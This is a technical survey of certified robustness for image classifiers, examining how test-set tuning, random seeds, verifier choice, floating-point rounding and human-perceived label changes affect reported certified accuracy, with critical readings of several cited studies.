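Suppose someone tries 300 settings, each giving a network with an expected certified accuracy of 64%, and the networks succeed or fail on each image independently. By a rough calculation, the best of them would score about 65.4% on 10,000 test images through luck alone. Several of the differences between methods in the tables above are smaller than this 1.4-point gain.

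Real networks' certification failures are far from independent, which makes the effect smaller. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, all six certified training methods in *CTBENCH* produced a certificate for 4,311 of the 10,000 test images, and none produced one for another 2,350. If failures were independent, these numbers would have been about 507 and 35. Some images are hard for every method, and only the remaining third, which some methods certified and others did not, affects the ranking.

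In their main experiments, Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of tuning settings on the test images, with 300 trials per method and benchmark, though they called this practice "clearly problematic". To measure its effect, they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings. They then compared the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy that each search achieved on the test images. Tuning on the test images gave better combinations in every case at 2/255 and in almost every case at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified training works on new images. Setting images aside may also have left fewer for training, which could explain part of the difference.

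### Variation between random seeds

A network's certified accuracy also depends on the random seed, which determines its initial weights and the order of the training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seed. They stopped each run once it reached 99.4% clean accuracy, then ran a complete verifier on 100 test images for up to five minutes per image. At radius 0.007, certified accuracy averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, compared with 0.057 points for clean accuracy.

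Le and Cao compare this spread with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, the largest being 9.85 points, and conclude that such results are probably unconvincing. But their networks had ordinary training, with no attack or bound in the loss, so training did not favour networks that are easy to certify. The spread was largest at a radius where about half the images could be certified. At a radius of 0.006, where average certified accuracy was 81.6%, the standard deviation was 22.3 points. Because these figures are for certified accuracy, networks trained from different seeds could differ in how robust they are, in how hard they are to verify, or in both.

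Picking the seed that does best on some images does not always help on others. Le and Cao split the 100 images in half and compared each network's results on the two halves. On MNIST the correlation was above 0.96, so a good seed on one half was almost always good on the other. On a set of Mars photographs, where the task is to detect frost, the correlation was as low as 0.31.

Certified training varies much less. *CTBENCH* repeated its runs with three seeds, and the standard deviation of certified accuracy was at most 0.68 points for any method and radius. That is small compared with the eight or nine points between IBP and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but it is enough to change the ranking at 8/255. There, STAPS ranked fifth of the six certified methods in the main results (35.11% certified accuracy) but first in the average over three seeds (35.32%).

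## How much does certified accuracy depend on the verifier?

The convergence theorem concerns accuracy certified by IBP, but most published certified accuracies come from branch and bound with a time limit. On the same network, the two accuracies can be close or very far apart. In *CTBENCH*'s experiments on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, switching from IBP to branch and bound raised certified accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for the IBP-trained network and 63.8 points for the MTL-IBP network.

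If IBP certifies every training image, a complete verifier with enough time will too. But a complete verifier can also certify images that IBP can't, so a certified accuracy of 64% under branch and bound doesn't show that training came close to the theorem's zero certified error.

### False negatives and mismatched training

How many robust images a verifier fails to certify depends on the network as well as the verifier. Training against one bound pushes the weights towards values that make that bound tight, but it doesn't directly reduce the errors a different verifier would make. A network can therefore look weak under a verifier that wasn't used to train it.

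Maleki and Adibi show this with two MNIST networks, each with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Grad-NN was trained with a penalty based on semidefinite programming, and LP-NN was trained against a linear relaxation. One of their verifiers, LP-cert, also uses a linear relaxation, which treats each ReLU separately. The other, SDP-cert, introduces a variable for every product of two values in the network and requires the matrix of these variables to have no negative eigenvalues, as a matrix of actual products would. This captures dependencies between neurons that LP-cert misses, but takes far longer to compute.

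At radius 0.1, Grad-NN is at least as robust as LP-NN, even though LP-cert certified only 42% of the images for Grad-NN and 82% for LP-NN. SDP-cert certified 88% for Grad-NN, and an attack succeeded on 12% of the images for LP-NN, so LP-NN can be robust on at most 88%. The 40-point difference in LP-cert's results comes from its false negatives.

LP-cert can also be exact. At radius 0.25, it certified 78% of the images for LP-NN, and the attack succeeded on the other 22%, so LP-cert missed no robust image.

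SDP-cert's results for LP-NN are less trustworthy. They are identical to its results for Grad-NN at all four radii tested. Maleki and Adibi say the equal accuracies at radius 0.1 are what one would expect from a verifier that is independent of the training. But the average run times also match to a hundredth of a minute, which is very unlikely for two different networks. The table probably lists one network's results for both.

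### Two verifiers in sequence

An image is robust if any sound verifier certifies it. Maleki and Adibi use this in a method they call cascading, which runs LP-cert on every image and SDP-cert only on the images that LP-cert fails to certify. Cascading certifies at least as many images as either verifier alone. The table gives the results for Grad-NN.

| Radius | LP-cert | SDP-cert | Both in sequence | Attacked accuracy |
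|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 90% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 66% | 68% | 72% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 42% |

At radius 0.15, certified and attacked accuracy are equal, so the true robust accuracy on these images is exactly 84%. With LP-cert alone, we would know only that it is at least 14%.

At radius 0.25, the combination raises certified accuracy from 22% to 36%. Maleki and Adibi's text gives 48% as the upper limit on true robust accuracy, but in their table the attack breaks 58% of the images, which leaves at most 42%. If the table is correct, the certification gap is at most 6 points rather than 12.

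The reported percentages are all even numbers, which suggests a sample of about 50 images. The 14-point gain would then correspond to seven images. A larger sample would have taken very long to test, because SDP-cert took five and a half hours per image at radius 0.1. At that rate, the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images would take more than six years. Running LP-cert first cut the average to about three hours per image.

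At radius 0.25, SDP-cert alone certified far fewer images than the combination, which is odd because it is supposed to be the tighter verifier. The two verifiers certified 14% and 22% of the images separately and exactly 36% together, so no image was certified by both. By the same arithmetic, SDP-cert certified all but 2 of LP-cert's 14 percentage points at radius 0.2. Maleki and Adibi explain that the optimisation problem is so demanding that the solver fails to converge on some images, which then stay uncertified despite the tighter relaxation.

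The relaxation itself may also contribute. As Maleki and Adibi write it, SDP-cert leaves out the upper line of the triangle relaxation, so it isn't tighter for every network. Consider

f(x) = 0.8 + 0.75x − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 3.

The smallest output is 0.05, at both ends of the range. The linear relaxation uses the triangle's upper line for the ReLU, 0.75(x + 1), which gives a lower bound of exactly 0.05, so it certifies this example. The semidefinite relaxation allows the ReLU to output 1.25 at x = 0.5, where its real output is 0.5. This lowers the bound to −0.075, so the relaxation fails to certify the example even with a perfect solver. Adding the triangle's upper line to the semidefinite relaxation would fix this.

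### A verifier between the linear and the semidefinite

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) look for a compromise in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*. Their verifier, SOCP-cert, starts from the full triangle relaxation and adds variables for at most 32 products per hidden layer. It chooses most of these products based on which ReLUs have a wide range of possible inputs and strongly influence the margin. For each product p of two values, with variables A and B for their squares, it requires p² ≤ A·B. This is a second-order cone constraint, and a few dozen of them take much less computation than a condition on the whole matrix.

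On Grad-NN at radius 0.1, LP-cert certified 12.31% of the images, SOCP-cert 52.31% and SDP-cert 86.15%, while accuracy under attack was 90%. SOCP-cert took about 19 seconds per image. Trying the three verifiers in turn on each wrong class, with a faster version of SDP-cert last, matched SDP-cert's certified accuracy in 45 minutes per image instead of 329.

The 12.31% certified accuracy from LP-cert is hard to reconcile with the 42% that Maleki and Adibi report for the same network, radius and verifier. The newer percentages, including the 12.31%, fit a sample of 65 images, and chance alone is unlikely to produce a 30-point difference between samples of about 50 and 65. The two studies may have implemented LP-cert differently. If so, certified accuracy depends on how the verifier is implemented as well as which verifier is used.

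The choice of verifier made an even larger difference for a small convolutional network on MNIST. At radius 0.01, LP-cert certified none of the images, while SOCP-cert certified 86.67%.

Maleki and colleagues also compared SOCP-cert with α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier that combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound. They tested networks trained with several kinds of bound on 300 MNIST images and 200 CIFAR-10 images. In the table, Dual-WK means training against a linear relaxation.

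| Data and radius | Training method | SOCP-cert | α,β-CROWN | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 88.33% | 87.33% | 88.67% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | CROWN-IBP | 94.33% | 93.67% | 94.67% |
| MNIST, 0.15 | CROWN-IBP, trained at 0.1 | 8.00% | out of memory | 32.00% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 71.67% | 70.33% | 78.33% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Dual-WK | 51.00% | 48.33% | 51.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP, trained at 2/255 | 39.50% | 39.50% | 39.50% |
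| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Dual-WK, trained at 2/255 | 29.00% | 28.50% | 31.50% |

In the main comparison, both verifiers finished on 14 combinations of network and radius. SOCP-cert certified more images in ten of them, the same number in three and fewer in one. Its largest lead was 2.67 percentage points, or eight images.

An incomplete verifier can certify more inputs than a complete one only when computation is limited. Maleki and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN 120 seconds per property, at most 10,000 subproblems, and a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. SOCP-cert took about as long on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it took around 305 seconds per image, compared with 120 for α,β-CROWN. The CIFAR-10 results therefore don't show that SOCP-cert would certify more images if both had equal time.

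A small gap between certified and attacked accuracy can also widen quickly as the radius grows. For the CROWN-IBP network trained at radius 0.1, SOCP-cert's certified accuracy is within 0.34 points of attacked accuracy at the training radius, but 24 points below it at radius 0.15. Branch and bound could not narrow the gap at 0.15 because it ran out of memory.

### Time limits and the 2026 competition

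More computing time does not remove the problem for the best current networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN again won this annual competition, in which verifiers run on shared problems and hardware. Konstantin Kaulen proposed one of the new benchmarks, which uses six networks trained with MTL-IBP.

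Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The undecided images are those that timed out, so adding their share to certified accuracy gives an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

| Data, radius and network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit on true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
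| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's, but the wide network could still be more robust, because the verifier timed out on more than twice as many of its images. Someone choosing by certified accuracy would pick the standard network, perhaps only because it is easier to verify.

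Verification timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images across the six networks. At 1,000 seconds each, these images used about 35 days of computing without producing an answer. Kaulen therefore calls complete verification a major bottleneck, because better training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computing.

For the competition, Kaulen chose ten images per network, including three on which α,β-CROWN had timed out and three on which it had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. The resulting 60 instances are far harder on average than a random sample.

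| Verifier | Proved robust | Found an adversarial example | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 27 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 40 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 44 |

On these 60 images, certified accuracy would be 45% with α,β-CROWN and 10% with PyRAT. Three other tools found some adversarial examples but proved no image robust. Together, the tools proved 27 images robust and found adversarial examples for 12 others, including one that Vibecheck found and α,β-CROWN missed. True robust accuracy on the 60 images is therefore between 45% and 80%.

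No tool solved the remaining 21 instances. Only 18 of the 60 had timed out in Kaulen's run, so α,β-CROWN had already decided at least three of the 21. The competition's rules allow at most six hours per benchmark, or an average of six minutes per instance, and the hardware may also have differed. Certified accuracy can therefore change with the compute budget even when the network, images and verifier stay the same.

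Another benchmark in the competition uses ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs can switch. This makes verification harder but leaves every output the same. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks, and the property to verify holds in 96 of its 120 instances. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 96, PyRAT proved 70, and n2v proved nine.

### High certification rates after adversarial training

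*CTBENCH* and De Palma tried samples of ten and 500 CIFAR-10 images on adversarially trained networks and certified almost none at radius 2/255. Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) report much higher rates in *Veriphi*. Using α,β-CROWN's bounds and a limit of 60 seconds per image, they certified 94% of 512 CIFAR-10 images for a PGD-trained network at radius 0.001, 80% at 0.004 and 58% at 0.008.

Much of the contrast comes from the radius. A radius of 0.001 is about an eighth of 2/255, so only the 58% at 0.008 is comparable with the other studies. Deshmukh and colleagues also trained against perturbations of up to 8/255, four times the largest radius they tested. Their network is small, with about 191,000 parameters, whereas the other two studies used a much larger seven-layer convolutional network. A smaller network usually has fewer ReLUs that can switch, so its bounds tend to be tighter. Sampling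 error is only about two points for 512 images, which is too small to explain the difference.

The rates may also not be certified accuracies in the usual sense. A certified accuracy of 94% would require a clean accuracy of at least 94%. Deshmukh and colleagues report no clean accuracy, but the PGD-trained network that Mao and colleagues tested at 8/255 had a clean accuracy of only 69.3%. The small network that Deshmukh and colleagues used is unlikely to have done so much better. The rates may cover only images that the network classifies correctly, or they may count any prediction that provably stays the same, even if it is wrong. If they cover only correctly classified images and clean accuracy is 50%, the 58% rate would correspond to a certified accuracy of 29%.

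On MNIST, the certification rate for an IBP-trained network rises from 18% at radius 0.01 to 78% at radius 0.08. But a proof at 0.08 also covers every smaller radius, so about 78% of the images must be robust at 0.01 too. Either the verifier failed to certify about 60% of the images at 0.01 despite their being robust, or the experiment contains an error. An error seems more likely, because bounds normally get tighter as the radius shrinks.

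In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that IBP training fails on CIFAR-10, possibly because the images have more input values than MNIST digits. Their IBP-trained network had a certification rate of 0% at radius 0.008. The number of inputs cannot be the whole explanation, because *CTBENCH* certified 54% of the test images at almost the same radius for its own IBP-trained network, using only plain interval bounds. The certified part of the loss probably had little effect in the *Veriphi* training run, because the IBP-trained network's rates are close to those of the ordinarily trained one at every radius (for example, 10% and 13% at 0.004).

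## When does certified accuracy overstate real robustness?

In all the certification gaps in the earlier sections, certified accuracy underestimates robustness, as it must if the verifier is sound. But the soundness guarantee assumes that the network computes with real numbers, that the input lies inside the perturbation box, and that the original image's label is correct everywhere in that box. Certified accuracy can overstate robustness when one of these assumptions fails.

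### Proofs in real numbers, networks in floating point

Most networks run in 32-bit floating point (float32), which keeps 24 binary digits of each number. Just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, float32 can store only even whole numbers, so a computer rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216. Suppose a network computes its margin as

1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ − 0.5.

The exact result is 0.5, so the prediction is correct. A computer that adds from left to right loses the 1 in the first addition and ends with −0.5, which is a wrong prediction. If it subtracts the two large numbers first, it gets 0.5. Software libraries order additions for speed, so the same weights can give different answers on different machines.

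A verifier is also a program, so rounding can push its bound above the true value. IBP can prevent this by rounding the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up. In the example, the first addition then gives the interval [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2] and the final interval is [−0.5, 1.5], so IBP does not certify. The wider intervals also account for rounding in the network, provided the network adds the numbers in the same order.

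In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that a complete verifier can return wrong certificates for trained networks. They darkened test images until the verifier could only just certify them, then searched for a misclassified point in the box of perturbations it had certified. They repeated the search for five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch. It succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10.

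These numbers are not error rates for certified accuracy, because Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier could certify. Their search always succeeded when it started from a point with a margin below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, and never when the margin was above 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. If the worst-case margins of test images are spread evenly over a range of about 1, about three images in 10,000 have a margin below 3.2 × 10⁻⁴.

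A loose bound gives some protection against false certificates. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images in the experiment but none of the darkened ones. This protection disappears if an attacker can choose the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN issued a false certificate, and found adversarial examples for that network under all five ways of computing the convolution.

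In specially built networks, the error can extend well beyond a thin region at the decision boundary. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, constructed networks that a complete verifier reported as robust over their whole input range, although part of that range belonged to the other class. They also showed that such a network can hide a backdoor in an ordinary classifier, so that a pattern in the input triggers behaviour the verifier does not detect. This matters if an authority certifies networks that someone else supplies. A very small random change to the weights defeats this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

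### How much rounding matters for ordinary networks

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether Lipschitz certificates are loose enough to absorb rounding errors. The certifier computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, so rounding errors come only from the network. It certifies robustness to input changes of limited Euclidean length.

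Murray found false certificates for ordinary trained networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST (a set of clothing images) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10, an attack found no 8-bit image that refuted any test image's certificate. Rounding therefore probably did not noticeably inflate the certified accuracies in the earlier sections, which come from networks that nobody tampered with.

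In the earlier example, the convergence theorem permits a radius of 6 × 10⁻²⁴. A box that small around a uniformly mid-grey image contains no other image that even 64-bit floating point can represent.

Murray then altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, while leaving the network's behaviour in real arithmetic almost unchanged. The MNIST network's clean accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius. The attack refuted 24 of those certificates, or 0.25%. It refuted 2.5% of the certificates for the altered Fashion MNIST network and 7.9% for the altered CIFAR-10 network. The true share of false certificates could be higher in each case, because the attack can miss counterexamples.

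Certifying at a slightly larger radius than the one claimed is a tempting repair, but Jia and Rinard warn that it guarantees nothing, since rounding errors can be much larger than the added safety margin. They discuss three sounder options:

- Exact arithmetic in the verifier would remove its own errors, but it is slow, and the resulting proof applies only to a network that also computes exactly.
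- Safe rounding of every bound is cheaper, but it depends on how the network carries out its calculations.
- Restricting weights and neuron values to multiples of fixed steps allows the computer to round away the accumulated error completely.

Murray's repair is to bound the rounding error and require a larger margin. The new check certifies an image if, for every other class,

computed lead over that class > L·ε + E₁ + E₂,

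where L limits how fast this lead can change in real arithmetic. E₁ bounds the rounding error at the original image, and E₂ bounds it at every other image within the radius. The next table shows certified accuracy with and without this allowance for rounding. In the last column, measurements from a more precise run of the same network tighten E₁ and E₂.

| Data and Euclidean radius | Real arithmetic assumed | Worst-case rounding allowed for | With measurements |
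|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

Accounting for rounding error reduces the share of certified images only slightly, except on CIFAR-10. The bound on rounding error grows with the norm of the input vector, which on CIFAR-10 is about 207 times the radius. For a network with the same architecture that classifies handwritten characters, the ratio is 35, and the share of certified images fell by only 1.16 percentage points.

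The attack refuted no certificate for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so most of the certificates that network lost under the repair are probably true. For a network from a trusted source, the repair therefore replaces a negligible overestimate of robustness with a substantial underestimate. The repair is more useful for networks from untrusted sources, because the new check certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard radii.

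Accounting for rounding can lower other verifiers' certified accuracy even more. DeepPoly's certified accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 network, for a small box inside the Euclidean ball, fell from 41.26% to 3.00% when Murray accounted for only part of the float32 rounding. Most verifiers ignore rounding. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

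### Attacks that leave the box

Many changes that people barely notice alter some pixels by more than ε, so a certificate for the box doesn't cover them. An MNIST digit consists of nearly white strokes on black, so moving it sideways by one pixel changes some pixels along its edges by almost 1. The largest radius commonly used on MNIST is 0.3, so the shifted image is far outside the box. Small rotations have the same effect.

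Certified accuracy under one norm can also overstate robustness under another. The ℓ∞ box of radius ε contains every change with a Euclidean length of up to ε, but it excludes some slightly longer changes, such as altering a single pixel by a little more than ε. A certificate for the box at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 therefore guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 2/255. Mangal and colleagues chart progress in Euclidean certification at a radius of 36/255, which is 18 times as large.

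*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports results for an existing MNIST network trained with PGD at radius 0.3. Its accuracy under attack was 92% at that radius, 7% at 0.4, and 0% when the attack could change 25 pixels by any amount, so its true robust accuracy against such pixel changes was also 0%. This network had no certificates, but certifying it at 0.3 would not have changed its weights or these results.

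Physical attacks often make large changes to a small part of an image. Mangal and colleagues list glasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition, and patches that make a vehicle's software classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. But an attacker needs control of every pixel to use the whole box, and many real attackers don't have it. Certified accuracy may be too pessimistic against attackers who have less control and stay inside the box.

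### When keeping the label is the wrong answer

Requiring the original label everywhere in the box is right only if every image in the box shows the same thing as the original. That condition fails on MNIST at a radius of 0.5, because every box then contains the same uniform grey image. Tramèr and colleagues studied radii of 0.3 and 0.4.

The researchers altered 100 random test images automatically. For each one, a program searched for a similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts, rotations and changes of size, and then moved the test image towards it as far as the box allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then classified the altered images, mixed with unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label different from the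 original.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a CROWN-IBP network, which had a certified accuracy of at least 87% at radius 0.4, on the images altered at that radius.

| Radius and method | People saw a different digit | Certified network agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, automatic | 21% | not reported |
| 0.3, by hand | 26% | not reported |
| 0.4, automatic | 37% | 63% |
| 0.4, by hand | 88% | 12% |

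The certificates were correct. On the automatically altered images, the network still gave the original label 96% of the time, as one would expect from its certified accuracy. It disagreed with people because they had changed their minds and it had not. (The paper's introduction gives 60% instead of 63% for the automatic alterations, without explaining the difference.)

These figures also limit the network's robust accuracy when human judgement defines the correct label. If the 50 images are representative, the box around about 88% of test images contains an image that people read as a different digit. At least 87% of test images have a certificate, so at least 75% are in both groups, and the network must be wrong somewhere in the box around each of these. Its robust accuracy by human judgement is therefore at most about 25%, although its certified accuracy is 87%.

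Training for robustness can make this kind of error more common. Tramèr and colleagues compared networks on the automatically altered images, at radius 0.3, that people had relabelled. An ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of these images, and a network trained with PGD at that radius agreed on none. The comparison rests on only about 21 images, but agreement also fell steadily as the training perturbations grew. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported that classifiers trained to be robust within a norm ball are more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones.

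Ordinary test scores do not reveal the problem, because a network can score well by relying on a feature that predicts the label in a particular data set but does not define the label. Tramèr and colleagues describe a simple case with two important inputs. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the correct label. The second is 1 or −1, and its sign almost always matches the first input's sign in the collected data.

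A classifier that uses only the second input has nearly 100% robust accuracy at radius 0.99. But changing the first input by slightly more than 0.5 reverses the correct answer, and the classifier ignores that change. IBP is exact for this classifier, so IBP-certified accuracy is also nearly 100%. If the two signs agree on every training example, increasing the output weight can bring the certified training loss arbitrarily close to zero. Training can therefore converge almost perfectly to a classifier that is wrong somewhere in the box around every data point.

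Tramèr and colleagues suggest adding shifted and rotated images to the training data to make such accidental features less useful. In their experiments, this made networks agree with people more often, but the networks trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

The evidence that certified accuracy overstates real robustness is strongest for MNIST at large radii. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people and changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another. The usual certification radii for CIFAR-10 are 2/255 and 8/255, and Tramèr and colleagues give no examples of changes that small altering what people see.

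Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding a better distance measure, one that always places images with the same meaning closer together than images with different meanings, is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a distance, a classifier would need only one correctly labelled example per class to classify every image perfectly, by picking the nearest example.

### From tested images to new ones

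The theorem of Mangal and colleagues, mentioned earlier, connects certified accuracy with accuracy on new images under attack. It considers an adversary who receives each new image and adds any change within the radius, possibly at random. The proof compares the network's accuracy on the altered images with its expected certified accuracy on unaltered ones:

1. Accuracy on the altered images is the probability that the network gives each altered image its correct label.
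2. By assumption, no allowed change alters the correct label, so the original image's label can take its place.
3. Replacing the adversary's change with the worst allowed change can only lower this probability.
4. If the network is correct on the original image and a sound verifier certifies it, the network is also correct under the worst change.

Accuracy under attack is at least the expected certified accuracy. If a network has a certified accuracy of 64% on 10,000 test images not used for tuning, the Hoeffding margin is 1.4 points, so the lower limit on its accuracy under attack is about 62.6%.

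The relabelled MNIST digits violate the assumption in step 2, and a false certificate caused by rounding would break step 4. The theorem also assumes that the new images, before any attack, come from the same distribution as the test images. If a deployed camera produces darker pictures than those in the test set, the lower limit no longer applies, even without an attack.

A second theorem by Mangal and colleagues does not depend on the test set, because it covers a system that runs the verifier on every image it receives and abstains unless the verifier certifies the prediction. Suppose an attacker has altered an image by at most ε. The original is then within ε of the received image, so a certificate at radius ε proves that the network would have given the original the same label. This holds for every input, but the label may still be wrong.

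An attacker can also try to make the system abstain. Certifying the original image at radius ε does not prevent this, because the altered image needs a certificate for its own box, part of which may lie outside the original box. If IBP certifies the original at radius 2ε, it also certifies every altered image at radius ε, because the larger box contains all the smaller ones. Certified accuracy at 2ε therefore measures the share of images guaranteed a correct answer, without abstention, under attacks of radius ε.

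Checks of this kind have to be fast. Mangal and colleagues recommend Lipschitz certificates, where most of the computation happens before deployment. IBP would also be fast enough for many uses, but branch and bound often would not.

### The case for certifying anyway

Mangal and colleagues defend certification against the objection that real attackers do not stay inside norm balls. They regard robustness to small norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement for networks in security-critical uses. A network that fails under tiny changes is unsafe whatever else an attacker might do, so low true robust accuracy is informative even if high true robust accuracy is not enough to establish safety.

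They also argue that methods for norm balls carry over to other kinds of change. The rotated versions of an image do not form a norm ball, but the allowed angles form an interval, so a verifier can certify rotations by bounding the angle instead of the pixels. This answers only part of the objection, because an existing certificate for the pixel box still doesn't cover rotations, and somebody has to anticipate each kind of change.

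The two sides agree more about human perception than their titles suggest. Mangal and colleagues also think that similarity of meaning cannot be defined formally in general. A second network could judge whether two images mean the same thing, but an attacker could fool both networks at once, which would make the certificate worthless. They conclude that having any proof requires accepting a simple, imperfect distance measure.

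The strongest argument for using certified accuracy instead of attacked accuracy is that a valid certificate rules out every successful attack within its radius, including attacks not yet invented. Attacked accuracy depends on the attacks available at the time, so a better attack can lower it later.

Mangal and colleagues accept that a network should change its answer when an image's meaning changes, and their theorem assumes that no change within the radius alters the meaning. The remaining disagreement is about small radii. Tramèr and colleagues found that even training at radii below 0.1 on MNIST made networks more likely to ignore meaningful changes of 0.3 or 0.4. These changes are larger than the training radius, so ignoring them would not contradict a certificate at that radius. But the result suggests that training for robustness within a radius can make a network less reliable beyond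 it, and certified accuracy at that radius does not measure this loss.
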